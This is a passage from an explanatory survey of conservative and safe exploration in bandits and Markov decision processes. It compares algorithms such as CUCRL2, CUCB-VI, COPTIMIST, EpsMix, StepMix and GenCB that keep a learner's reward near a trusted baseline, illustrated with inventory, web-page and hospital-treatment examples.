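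Their algorithm mixes the baseline with a learning algorithm whose regret is at most R. The learner starts with a weight of 1/R. When the data suggest that some other strategy would have beaten the baseline by more than 2R in total, the algorithm doubles the learner's weight and restarts it, which begins a new phase. With weight w, a phase loses at most wR relative to the baseline, and it gains at least wR if it ends with a doubling. The algorithm's expected loss relative to the baseline is therefore never more than 1. In the fourth phase, for example, it can lose at most 8, but it has already gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.

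With this guarantee, regret relative to the best arm is of order √n / p, though Müller and colleagues could prove only that √(n/p) is unavoidable. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives an algorithm that matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors and also handles delayed feedback. Suppose Zonlex's baseline shows page A to 90% of visitors and each of four other pages to 2.5%, so that p = 0.025. Over 10,000 rounds, the older bound is 4,000 and the newer one about 630, compared with about 220 without any protection. However, the guarantee is relative to this mixture. If page A is better than the others, the mixture gets fewer clicks than always showing page A would, for as long as it runs.

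Hu and colleagues also compared their algorithm with Wu and colleagues' adversarial strategy in a simulation with 100 arms and 50,000 rounds, and Hu's algorithm lost less. The baseline in the simulation gave about 90% of its weight to the arm that turned out to be best, so the comparison does not show how much either method loses when the baseline is poor.

None of these results settles Wu and colleagues' question, which still appears to be open. It concerns a baseline that always plays one arm and a constraint that must hold in every round with high probability. The best proven penalty for that case remains K / (αμ₀)².

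## What changes when actions affect future states?

In a bandit, an organisation that has just run a bad trial can start to recover in the next round by returning to the baseline, which earns its usual reward and adds αμ₀ to the budget. In an MDP, the trial may also have changed the state, and the baseline may do badly in the new state for some time.

Suppose a shop sells exactly two units of a product each month. Each sale earns a profit of 6, and storage costs 1 per month for every unit in stock after deliveries. The baseline restocks to two units whenever the shop has fewer, so it earns 2 × 6 − 2 = 10 a month. With α = 0.1, the floor rises by 9 a month, so each month on the baseline adds 1 to the budget. After nine such months, a learning algorithm tries ordering 12 units. It then returns to the baseline, which orders nothing until the excess stock is gone.

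| Month | Units in stock | Profit | Budget at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 10 | 2 | −7 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | −12 |
| 13 | 6 | 6 | −15 |
| 14 | 4 | 8 | −16 |
| 15 | 2 | 10 | −15 |
| 30 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

A check that covers only the month of the order would allow it, because the shop has saved 9 and falls 9 short of the floor that month. But the order uses up 25 in total, most of it after the shop has returned to the baseline, so the shop should have saved for 25 months first.

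### Four ways to write the constraint

Garcelon and colleagues considered four versions of the baseline constraint for systems that run continuously and never restart.

**Long-run averages.** The simplest way to adapt the bandit formula is to replace each arm's expected reward with a policy's gain, which is its average reward per step over an unlimited run. The baseline's gain is 10. A policy that orders 12 units whenever the shop runs out has a gain of 5, because its monthly profits cycle through 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Under this constraint, month 10 counts as 5 and months 11 to 14 count as 10 each. The total is 45, exactly the floor for five months, so the order meets the constraint even though the shop earned only 20 in those months. Gain is a long-run average, and an algorithm that keeps switching policies may never follow one long enough to earn it.

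A constraint that compares the rewards actually received with those the baseline would have received takes the state into account. But as in bandits, an algorithm can violate such a constraint through bad luck alone, and allowing for bad luck would make the constraint looser and looser.

Comparing expected rewards, averaged over all possible runs, removes the luck and still takes account of the state, but the operator sees only one run. In principle, the operator could build a model of the system and simulate the whole algorithm in it many times. If the model's error after t steps is ε_t, the error in the simulated total is about t × ε_t. Garcelon and colleagues point out that ε_t cannot shrink as fast as 1/t, so the error in the total keeps growing. For example, if ε_t is 1/√t, the error in the total is about 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million.

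**Expected rewards given the policies actually run.** Garcelon and colleagues chose this version:

E[r₁ + … + r_t | π₁, …, π_t] ≥ (1 − α) × E[r₁ + … + r_t | baseline] for every t

Here r_i is the reward in step i and π_i is the policy that the algorithm ran in that step. The left side treats these policies as a schedule fixed in advance and averages over the rewards and states it could have produced. Suppose sales varied, and the algorithm placed its large order only because sales in month 9 were unusually high. An average over all possible runs would include runs with normal sales, in which the algorithm would have ordered something else. The left side leaves out those runs, so the algorithm only has to evaluate a list of known policies, which it can do from its data. Because the schedule depends on chance, the constraint has to hold with high probability.

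### How CUCRL2 tests a policy

Garcelon and colleagues designed CUCRL2 for this constraint by adding a baseline check to the optimistic algorithm UCRL2. It works in phases, following one policy in each. The paper calls these phases episodes, but the system does not restart between them. Each phase goes as follows.

1. **Build the set of plausible models.** For every action in every state, compute the average reward and the frequency of each next state, with confidence intervals around both. Every MDP that fits inside these intervals is plausible. With high probability, the true one is among them.
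2. **Find the optimistic policy.** This is the policy with the highest gain in any plausible model.
3. **Evaluate that policy pessimistically.** Keep the policy fixed and find its lowest gain, g⁻, in any plausible model.
4. **Correct for transient effects.** Subtract the most that an unfavourable starting state could cost.
5. **Test the total.** Add the result to the lower bounds for all earlier phases, and compare the sum with (1 − α) times the most that the baseline could have earned.
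6. **Run a policy.** If the total passes, run the optimistic policy until the phase ends. Otherwise, run the baseline.

The correction in step 4 uses a policy's bias, h(s), which is the total reward it gains or loses, relative to its gain, by starting in state s. In the shop, the baseline with ten units left over earns 8, 6, 4 and 2 less than usual over four months, so h(10) = −20. With no units left over, h(0) = 0. The expected total over n steps is

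n × g + h(starting state) − average h(final state)

For months 11 to 14, this gives 4 × 10 − 20 − 0 = 20, as in the table. The states in which the policies will start and finish aren't known exactly, so the algorithm uses the span, the difference between the highest and lowest values of h. The total must lie between n × g − span and n × g + span.

Leaving out a small numerical error, the test in step 5 is

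Σ (n_j × g_j⁻ − span_j) ≥ (1 − α) × (t × g_b + span_b)

The sum runs over all phases, including the proposed one, and n_j is the length of phase j. Garcelon and colleagues assume that the operator knows the baseline's g_b and span_b from historical data. CUCRL2 can also estimate them, but then the test becomes very pessimistic.

The test depends on the length of the proposed phase, which is unknown in advance because a UCRL2 phase ends when the algorithm has taken some action in some state more often than in all previous phases together. CUCRL2 therefore adds a rule that a phase can be at most one step longer than the previous one. If the policy's pessimistic gain is below the floor, the test uses the longest possible phase length. If the gain is above the floor, the test treats the phase as earning exactly the floor.

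This test covers only the exploratory phase, but the shop's problems continue afterwards. The baseline's span covers them by adding 20 to the baseline's assumed earnings, an amount the baseline would not have earned from an empty shop. Any phase that passes the test therefore leaves a true budget of at least 0.9 × 20 = 18, of which clearing the excess stock uses 16.

The corrections delay exploration for a long time, because every phase needs one, even if it runs the baseline. The shop's first phase lasts one month, and each later phase is one month longer than the last. A baseline phase of n months adds n to the provable budget, but its correction subtracts 20, so the first 19 phases reduce the budget. No exploratory policy could pass the test until the baseline had run for 40 phases, or 820 months. Treating consecutive baseline phases as a single phase would shorten the wait to 38 months,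 since the policy does not change between them.

CUCRL2 learns from both baseline and exploratory steps, whereas CLUCB, the linear bandit algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues, estimates its weights only from exploratory actions. In an MDP, baseline steps provide information about how the system moves between states, which helps to evaluate other policies.

### The number of baseline steps

For a system that never restarts, regret is usually T × g⋆ minus the total reward, where g⋆ is the highest gain of any policy. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the best policy's expected total reward differs from T × g⋆ by at most the span of its bias.

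Garcelon and colleagues prove that CUCRL2 has regret of order √T, the same rate as UCRL2, and satisfies the constraint at every step with high probability. But their bound on the number of baseline steps also grows like √T, whereas the bound for Conservative UCB does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors.

One reason for the difference is the transient correction. The number of phases can grow roughly like √T, and each phase uses up one span of provable budget, while each baseline step restores αg_b. Random movements between states add another term of order √T. The baseline's share of the steps still tends to zero. Ignoring constants, √T steps are 1% of the first 10,000 and 0.1% of the first million.

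Each baseline step loses g⋆ − g_b, so the proven bound on the penalty grows at the same rate as UCRL2's regret. Under the theorem, the constraint could therefore multiply the regret by a factor that doesn't shrink over time, instead of adding a roughly fixed amount as in a bandit.

### Why every policy has to reach every state

UCRL2 needs the MDP to be communicating, which means that for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) makes the same assumption. The diameter D is the average time the fastest policy takes to get between the most distant pair of states.

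CUCRL2's theorem requires the MDP to be ergodic, meaning that every policy eventually reaches every state. Its bounds depend on a "worst-case" diameter Υ, the time the slowest policy takes to get from one state to another, which is usually much larger than the ordinary diameter D.

Optimistic planning needs only the weaker assumption because it chooses the policy. If one state is much worse than another, a good policy leaves it within about D steps, so the difference in total reward between the two starting points is limited. Pessimistic evaluation has to work with a given policy. Suppose a shop has two suppliers, and a policy always reorders from whichever one it used last. It earns 10 a month forever if it starts with the good supplier and 2 if it starts with the bad one. Another policy could switch suppliers, so the MDP is communicating. But this policy has no single gain, and the difference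 between its two starting points grows by 8 every month, so no fixed correction is large enough to cover it.

Ergodicity is a strong assumption. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) argues that most physical systems don't meet even the weaker requirement that some policy can reach any state from any other, because they would break before the algorithm had explored much. For example, a robot that falls down the stairs may have no policy that takes it back to the top.

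The inventory problem on which Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 is not ergodic either. Under a policy that never orders, the shop empties and stays empty, so Υ is infinite and the regret theorem gives no finite bound. The pessimistic evaluation can still work if demand can empty the shop from any stock level, because each policy then keeps returning to an empty shop or stays there, and so has a single gain.

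Garcelon and colleagues left open whether conservative exploration without restarts needs ergodicity. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) shows that pessimistic learning from a fixed dataset does not need ergodicity, even when some policies' long-run average reward depends on the starting state. However, the dataset must include the states that a good policy passes through only on its way to its usual ones. If it has no data on those states, no amount of data on the usual states is enough. This result does not cover an algorithm that has to stay above a baseline while it collects the data.

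### The inventory experiment

The simulated shop holds up to six units, and demand is uniformly random. Placing an order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, storage costs 1 per unit, and each sale brings in 8. The baseline restocks to four units whenever it has fewer. With rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, the best policy earns 0.603 per step and the baseline 0.565, or about 94% as much. Garcelon and colleagues ran each algorithm for 70,000 steps and averaged the results over 100 runs.

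At first, CUCRL2's regret grew as fast as the baseline's, because the algorithm could not yet prove that any other policy was safe. It then alternated between the baseline and exploratory policies, and eventually behaved like UCRL2, sooner when α was larger. In the first 15,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the constraint at any value of α, whereas UCRL2 broke it a significant part of the time, most often when α was small.

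A second simulation modelled the maintenance of a machine with several components, using 121 states, four actions and α = 0.001. The baseline replaced components once they had deteriorated beyond a threshold, and took a random action 30% of the time. It earned 0.82 per step, compared with 0.89 for the best policy. UCRL2 violated the constraint for 53% of the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete breakdowns, while CUCRL2 never violated the constraint.

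These results are stronger evidence for the algorithm than for the theorem. In the inventory problem with α = 0.1, a single term of the bound allows more than 300,000 baseline steps, over four times the length of the experiment. The simulated version also used simplified confidence intervals and re-evaluated all past policies with the latest data. Re-evaluation raises the provable budget, as in Conservative UCB, but the regret proof does not allow it.

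The inventory problem is also a mild test of the new difficulty, because the baseline recovers quickly from any stock level. The span of its bias is 0.651, only slightly more than the baseline earns in one step.

### Problems that restart

In an episodic MDP, a bad decision can reduce rewards for the rest of the episode, but the policy's value already includes that loss. The next episode starts afresh, so running the baseline then yields its usual value. The constraint can therefore take the same form as in bandits.

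Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm for this case is called CUCB-VI. Before each episode, it computes an optimistic policy and a lower bound on that policy's value, in the same way as for a policy certificate. It runs the policy if

(sum of the lower bounds for all exploratory episodes, including this one) + (baseline's value × number of baseline episodes) ≥ (1 − α) × (baseline's value × number of episodes)

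If episodes start in different states, as when patients arrive with different symptoms, the test uses the baseline's value for each starting state. It needs no transient correction, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

In a simulation on a small grid with a goal and a pit, the baseline took a path around the pit, and α was 0.05. The unconstrained algorithm, UCB-VI, violated the constraint in 83% of the first 300 episodes.

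The original theorem greatly overstates the cost. For S states, A actions and H steps, it limits the added regret to the order of

S²AH⁵ × Δ₀ / [αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)]

where μ₀ is now the baseline's value per episode and Δ₀ its suboptimality gap. Yang and colleagues reduced S²AH⁵ to SAH³ by applying their budget calculation to an algorithm with lower regret. Consider an eight-week treatment with 10 patient states and three drugs. If the baseline is worth 4 points per patient, the best policy 6, and α is 0.1, the original bound allows about 10 million baseline patients, leaving out constants and logarithms. The newer one allows 16,000.

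Yang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve much on this figure for every problem of that size. A hospital with a few hundred patients therefore has no worst-case guarantee that the losses from learning will soon be small enough to accept. Its problem may be much easier than the worst case, but the hospital can't use the theorem to find out.

When there are too many states to list, Yang and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Their upper bound then has d³H⁴ in place of SAH³, while their lower bound has d²H³. They note that the best rate for such problems is unknown even without a baseline constraint.

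All these results concern the cumulative constraint. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies a stricter limit to each episode.

### Evaluating policies without a model

CUCRL2 and CUCB-VI estimate the effect of every action in every state, which is impossible when the state is continuous, such as a position and speed. Many model-free algorithms avoid this by estimating the value of the best policy directly. However, the baseline test needs a lower bound on the value of each policy that the algorithm has run or would run next.

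*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) gets this bound through importance sampling, which reweights the records of past episodes. Suppose a treatment lasts two weeks, and each week the baseline prescribes drug A with probability 0.9 and drug B with probability 0.1. A new policy would prescribe each with probability 0.5. The probability of prescribing A and then B is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the new policy and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the baseline, so the outcome of a patient who received that sequence gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.09 ≈ 2.8. The full probability of the patient's record also depends on how the patient responds to the drugs. Those response probabilities are unknown, but they are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio, so the calculation needs no model of the disease.

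If several policies have produced the data, the denominator is their average:

weight = (probability of the record under the new policy) / (average probability under the policies run so far)

A policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the total rewards in the records. Daoudi and colleagues' algorithm, COPTIMIST, adds a confidence radius to this estimate to choose the most promising policy. It then subtracts the radius from the estimate for each policy it has run, adds up the results, and runs the baseline instead if the total is below the floor. Each new episode can improve the estimates for all past policies.

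Some weights become very large in long episodes. Over eight weeks, the record of a patient who receives drug B every week has a weight of 5⁸, or about 390,000, but only one baseline patient in 100 million has such a record. The estimate then depends mostly on records that the hospital is unlikely to have. COPTIMIST caps the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it, so the confidence radius has to allow for the bias.

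The method also requires past policies to have tried what the candidate policies would do. Each candidate must produce records that overlap sufficiently with those of any mixture of policies the algorithm may have run. At the start, that mixture may consist of the baseline alone, so the baseline must explore, here by sometimes prescribing drug B. Designers can meet the requirement by considering only policies with enough randomness, but then the hospital's trusted policy must be partly random too.

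With enough overlap, the regret over K episodes is of order √K plus a penalty of the form Δ₀ / [αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)], multiplied by factors that depend on the amount of overlap and the complexity of the policies. As in CUCB-VI, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

Daoudi and colleagues compared COPTIMIST with CUCB-VI on a small grid. Neither broke the constraint, and CUCB-VI had lower regret, as one would expect where a model is easy to learn. They also tested COPTIMIST on a standard control problem with continuous position and speed, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. COPTIMIST again kept to the constraint and performed almost as well as the unconstrained version, which learned faster but violated the constraint for a time. However, α was 0.5, so the constraint allowed the algorithm to lose half of the baseline's reward. Daoudi and colleagues also capped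 the confidence radius at a hand-picked value, because the theoretical intervals might have made the algorithm too cautious, and the proof of safety does not cover the capped version. With other caps, the algorithm still found the best solution but needed more than 5,000 iterations.

### Checking before every action

The algorithms above choose a policy for a whole phase or episode and cannot change course if things go badly. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe a method called SOOPER that can switch to a trusted policy at any step. It limits a separate cost, such as damage to a robot, and requires the expected total cost of every episode to stay below a limit d. Before each action, it computes

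(cost so far in this episode) + (upper bound on the cost of taking the action and then following the trusted policy)

and takes the action only if the sum is below d. Otherwise, the trusted policy takes over. (Later costs count for less, through a discount factor.)

The second term starts from the current state, so it includes the reward lost during recovery. In the shop, a similar check on profit would count the profit lost during the months of clearing stock as part of the cost of the large order, and would postpone the order until the budget reached 25.

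SOOPER plans its exploration in a learned simulator, where an episode ends when the check would switch to the trusted policy. The final reward is a lower bound on what the trusted policy would earn from that state. This gives the learner an incentive to avoid states that trigger that switch, unless the trusted policy does well in them.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the cost limit, and they bound the regret. The proof assumes that the trusted policy stays within the limit in every model that is plausible at the start, and that small changes in state or action have small effects of known maximum size. SOOPER limits only cost, so its reward can still fall below the trusted policy's while it learns. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) also gives an algorithm that enforces cost limits in every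 episode, but this one chooses at random between an exploratory policy and a baseline, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit.

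## Can each round, each episode or the actual rewards be protected?

Under the cumulative baseline constraint, good service to some people can offset bad service to others. If a hospital's standard treatment helps half of all patients and α = 0.1, then after 90 patients on that treatment the hospital could give the next ten a treatment that never works.

A company that cares only about revenue can usually accept this, because money earned in one month covers a loss in the next. But the ten patients gain nothing from the good care of the earlier 90. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to the usual constraint for MDPs in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They note that existing algorithms use their budget by exploring for a whole episode, which in a hospital is one person's entire treatment. Businesses can have the same problem. On a streaming service,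 for example, one very bad film recommendation can change a customer's opinion of the whole service (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020, *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*).

### Small changes to the baseline

A stage-wise constraint applies the floor to every round, so extra reward from earlier rounds can't make up for a shortfall. If the arms are unrelated, the algorithm can never try an arm it has no data on, because that arm's reward might be zero. It can learn only if some actions are close enough to the baseline to be safe but different enough to be informative.

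Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, find such actions in linear bandits. In their medical example, an action is a combination of treatments, and the patient's expected response is a weighted sum of the amounts, with unknown weights. Instead of the plain baseline, the algorithm plays

(1 − ρ) × baseline + ρ × ζ

where ζ is a random vector, drawn afresh each time. In the version by Moradipari and colleagues, ζ has length 1. If the unknown weights have length at most S, then ζ alone cannot earn less than −S. The mixed action is therefore safe if

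(1 − ρ)r − ρS ≥ (1 − α)r, which means ρ ≤ αr / (r + S)

where r is the baseline's expected reward.

In one of Moradipari and colleagues' simulations, r = 0.5, S = 1 and α = 0.2, so the floor is 0.4 and ρ can be at most 0.067. With the true weights, each mixed action has an expected reward between 0.42 and 0.51. The early simulated rewards were close to 0.475.

Small changes are safe, but the algorithm learns slowly from them. At ρ = 0.067, the effect of a change is 15 times smaller than at full size while the noise is the same, so the algorithm needs 15² = 225 times as many rounds to estimate a weight equally well.

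Both algorithms leave this cautious phase once the new action's lower confidence bound is above the floor and there is enough data even in the direction that the data cover least. Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm, SEGE, then plays the action that looks best under the current estimates. Moradipari and colleagues use Thompson sampling, restricted to actions that are provably safe. Both have regret of order √T apart from logarithmic factors, as they would without the constraint. The amount of data SEGE requires grows like √t, so the proven bound on its number of cautious rounds does too. Moradipari and colleagues need only about log t, but their bound also depends heavily on α. If the operator doesn't know how far the baseline is from the best action, halving α can multiply the bound by 16.

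That bound can be very large even for small problems. Under the published formulas, the algorithm in the simulation above would stay in its cautious phase for more than 30,000 rounds. But its reward rose within the first 3,000, so the simulated version seems to have used a looser test than the one in the theorem.

An algorithm that stays above the floor in every round also satisfies the cumulative constraint, but the reverse is not true. Khezeli and Bitar showed this by comparing SEGE with CLUCB, a linear algorithm that constrains only the cumulative reward. The baseline's expected reward was 2.24, the best possible was 2.4, and the floor was 80% of the baseline. SEGE stayed above the floor in all 250 runs, whereas CLUCB fell below it early on. SEGE's regret grew faster at first because its constraint is stricter.

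These methods require actions that can be blended. A doctor can change a dose by a few per cent and a shop can do the same with a price, but Zonlex cannot show a visitor a page that is 93% page A and 7% page C. The reward must also be linear. If a drug does nothing below some minimum dose, it will look useless when added in small amounts.

### Choosing at random in each episode

An algorithm that can't blend two policies can still choose between them at random, as *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* does for episodic MDPs. The constraint is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode has an expected total reward of at least γ, which is somewhat below the baseline's value.

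The simpler of its two algorithms, EpsMix, draws either the baseline or the optimistic policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Suppose the baseline is worth 0.5, the floor is 0.45, and the new policy is untested and might earn 0. If the algorithm runs the new policy with probability p, the expected reward could be as low as

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 0.5

This is at least 0.45 only if p is at most 0.1. The permitted probability rises as data raise the new policy's lower confidence bound.

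| Lower bound for the new policy | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.20 | 17% |
| 0.35 | 33% |
| 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.45 or more | 100% |

The algorithm doesn't need to know the baseline's exact value, because it can use a lower bound on that value too. If this bound is 0.47 in the example, the probability of choosing the new policy falls from 10% to about 4%. If the bound is below 0.45, the algorithm runs the baseline to collect more data.

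Conservative UCB also starts by exploring once in every ten rounds at this tolerance, but it has to run the baseline nine times first. EpsMix can explore from the first episode if it is given the baseline's value in advance. It also can't carry unused exploration over to later episodes, so no patient faces worse odds because earlier patients did well.

However, the guarantee applies to patients only before the draw. One in ten gets the new policy, and for those patients the expected reward may be 0. A hospital that wants to protect every patient regardless of the draw can't use EpsMix until the new policy's own lower bound reaches the floor.

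The other algorithm, StepMix, usually takes a smaller risk. It considers a series of policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps and the optimistic policy afterwards. Take a three-week treatment with these lower bounds:

| Weeks on the baseline before switching | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 3 (never switches) | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.20 |

Switching to the new policy after two weeks is provably safe, because its lower bound of 0.47 is above the floor of 0.45. Switching after one week is not, because its lower bound is 0.39. StepMix chooses randomly between these two policies and can give the earlier switch a probability of (0.47 − 0.45) / (0.47 − 0.39) = 25%. Every patient gets the baseline in week 1 and the new policy in week 3, and the random draw decides week 2. A patient who draws the earlier switch has a lower bound of 0.39, compared with 0.20 for one who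 draws the new policy under EpsMix. But 0.39 is below the floor, so StepMix also protects patients only on average over its random choices.

In simulations with five states, five actions and three steps, neither algorithm broke the constraint, while an unconstrained optimistic algorithm broke it in early episodes. EpsMix learned slightly faster than StepMix, and a higher floor delayed both.

### The price of a limit on every episode

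Older algorithms for constrained MDPs can enforce the same floor if the operator defines cost as missing reward. The table compares proven regret bounds over K episodes of H steps each, in an MDP with S states and A actions. κ is the margin by which the baseline satisfies the floor or cost limit, and Δ₀ is the baseline's suboptimality gap. The table omits constants, logarithms and some smaller terms.

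| Algorithm | What it limits | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Running total of reward | √(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ₀ / [κ(κ + Δ₀)] |
| StepMix and EpsMix | Expected reward of each episode | √(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ₀ / κ² |
| DOPE | Expected cost of each episode | √(H⁶S²AK) / κ |
| OptPess-LP | Expected cost of each episode | √(H⁶S³AK) / κ |

In the earlier example of an eight-week treatment with 10 patient states and three drugs, the baseline is worth 4 points, the best policy is worth 6, and κ is 0.4. For large K, DOPE's bound is about 180 times StepMix's, and OptPess-LP's is about 570 times StepMix's. Protecting each episode instead of the running total makes the added term in StepMix's bound six times as large, because StepMix starts every episode with the same small allowance, no matter how well its earlier exploration went. No one has proved that the factor of six is necessary.

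The margin κ multiplies the whole regret for DOPE and OptPess-LP but only affects an added term for StepMix. A baseline floor is easier to work with than a separate cost limit because the best policy earns at least as much as the baseline, which puts it at least κ above the floor. Once the algorithm has enough data, the safety test no longer rejects good policies. With a separate cost limit, the best permitted policy may lie exactly on the limit. A cautious test rejects such a policy while any uncertainty remains, so the algorithm has to approach it slowly from the safe side.

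*DOPE* (2021) introduced the first of these two cost-limited algorithms, and *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) reduced its bound by a further factor of √H but kept the division by κ. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) list as an open question whether any algorithm can avoid that division. Their algorithm handles problems with too many states to list, if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. It runs the trusted policy only while its uncertainty about that policy is more than half of the safety margin. After that, a mixture of mostly the trusted policy and a little of the best one passes the test, so the algorithm can always try something new.

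*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration* compared four algorithms (StepMix, EpsMix, DOPE and OptPess-LP) in a simulation with only four states, two actions and three steps. None of them fell below the floor. DOPE was the first to leave the baseline, but it had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix because it explored less efficiently. OptPess-LP never left the baseline.

A limit on each step would be stricter still, but it can rule out useful behaviour. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can safely use a lot of power for a moment as long as its battery lasts the flight.

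### A separate budget for each patient

Xu and colleagues give each patient a separate exploration budget η. At each step, they compare two expected totals from the patient's current state s: V(s), which the baseline would earn, and Q(s, a), which the patient would get from action a now and the baseline afterwards. The constraint for each patient is

Σ max{ V(s) − Q(s, a), 0 } ≤ η

where the sum runs over all steps so far. Because of the maximum with zero, a good decision in week 5 cannot make up for a bad one in week 2. The baseline also improves over time, since the algorithm recomputes it from all the data after every patient. Once the algorithm has found a better treatment, later patients must receive that treatment or something nearly as good.

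The algorithm starts with an optimistic policy and adds up the most that each action could have cost the patient. When the total exceeds η/2, it switches to the baseline. On its own, this rule would teach the algorithm only about the first weeks of treatment, because the budget would often run out before the later ones. Xu and colleagues therefore spread one exploratory course of treatment over several patients:

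1. The first patient follows the optimistic policy until the budget runs out, say after week 3. The algorithm records the patient's state at that moment.
2. The next patient follows the baseline until reaching the same state. The optimistic policy then takes over until this patient's budget runs out.
3. The algorithm continues with further patients until it has eight weeks of optimistic treatment. Joined together, these pieces are equivalent to one complete exploratory course.

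The proof needs two strong assumptions. First, every policy must reach every state within half an episode on average, so that the algorithm can find the recorded state again. Second, no single action may harm a patient by more than η/2 in any state. If one wrong dose can kill, a hospital can meet this second condition only by setting η so high that the budget no longer protects anyone.

Under these assumptions, every patient's loss stays within η with high probability, and regret over N patients grows like √N. Xu and colleagues call the constraint's effect on regret negligible because it is a constant factor. But for an eight-week treatment with 10 states, three drugs and η = 1 point, the constant in their theorem is above 2,000 for up to a million patients.

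The method was tested on two simulated treatments. The first was for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and used a model based on the intensive-care records in the MIMIC-III dataset. The method learned about as fast as an unconstrained algorithm and CUCB-VI, the episodic algorithm that protects the running total, and it broke the per-patient limit much less often than either. But it satisfied the limit only "most of the time", and some of the averages came from as few as four runs.

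The second test simulated HIV treatment with continuous patient states. It used neural networks, and the algorithm looked for a state close to the recorded one because an exact match might never occur. The algorithm violated the limit considerably less than ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action. The table gives each method's best return, in millions, within 1,000 episodes.

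| Method | Best return |
|---|---|
| Per-patient budget, η = 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
| Per-patient budget, η = 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
| Per-patient budget, η = 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
| Always cautious (conservative Q-learning) | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that careful exploration improves on constant caution. The evidence for this is weak, because the differences are about as large as the margins of error and the middle budget did worse than the cautious method. The results do suggest that the limit did little harm in this simulation.

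This guarantee is the closest of those discussed here to what a patient would want, but it still concerns expected rewards.

### Rewards actually received

A guarantee on actual rewards has to hold despite bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* makes this possible by assuming that the baseline always pays the same known amount μ₀, like a bank deposit with fixed interest. The algorithm, GenCB, tries another arm in round t only if

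(rewards received from other arms) + μ₀ × (baseline rounds so far) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

Rewards cannot be negative, so the total stays above the floor even if the new trial yields no reward. If the test fails, GenCB plays the baseline, which adds exactly αμ₀ to the margin. The constraint therefore holds with certainty, without confidence intervals or a failure probability δ.

With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, GenCB makes its first trial in round 10, as does Conservative UCB. If that trial yields a reward of 1, the total is 5.5 and the floor for round 11 is 4.95, so GenCB can make a second trial immediately. Even if the second trial yields 0, it can make a third in round 12. Conservative UCB would return to the baseline after the first trial, whatever the reward.

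GenCB can use any standard bandit algorithm to choose the trials. The constraint adds a fixed amount to that algorithm's expected regret, however long it runs. In experiments with 24 to 144 arms and a baseline whose reward was exactly 0.7, GenCB satisfied the constraint and had clearly lower regret than Conservative UCB.

A known constant reward is rare outside finance. The guarantee also works if the baseline's reward varies within a known range, but the lowest value must be above zero. Zonlex's page A earns nothing from most visitors, so it doesn't qualify. GenCB protects only the running total, so an investor who uses it can still lose a whole year's stake if earlier gains cover the loss.

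The same paper extends the method to investors who dislike fluctuations. It scores an arm as w × mean − variance, where w is the weight on the mean, and requires the score of the rewards actually received to stay near the baseline's. The theorem requires αwμ₀ to be above 2, so with α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.7, w must be at least about 29. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so at these weights variance lowers an arm's score no more than a drop of 0.009 in its mean would. The constraint therefore depends almost entirely on the mean.

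Actual rewards can also help check a constraint on expected rewards. CLUCB2, Garcelon and colleagues' improved version of CLUCB, adds up the rewards received in m exploratory rounds and subtracts an allowance for luck of order √m. CLUCB's allowance is of order √(dm) for d features, because it estimates every weight before it estimates the total. With 35 features, that is about six times as large. CLUCB2 still needs the estimated weights to judge the next action, but only for that one round's reward.

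### Checks on set dates

Some operators need less protection than the cumulative constraint gives. A manager may look at the figures only once a week, and it then matters only that the total is above the floor on that day. Garcelon and colleagues adapted CLUCB2 to checkpoints that are T rounds apart. Before each trial, the algorithm asks whether it could still meet the next checkpoint by playing the baseline for all the remaining rounds. It therefore adds

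α × μ₀ × (rounds left until the checkpoint)

to its provable budget. (If the baseline's reward varies with the context, its lowest value replaces μ₀.)

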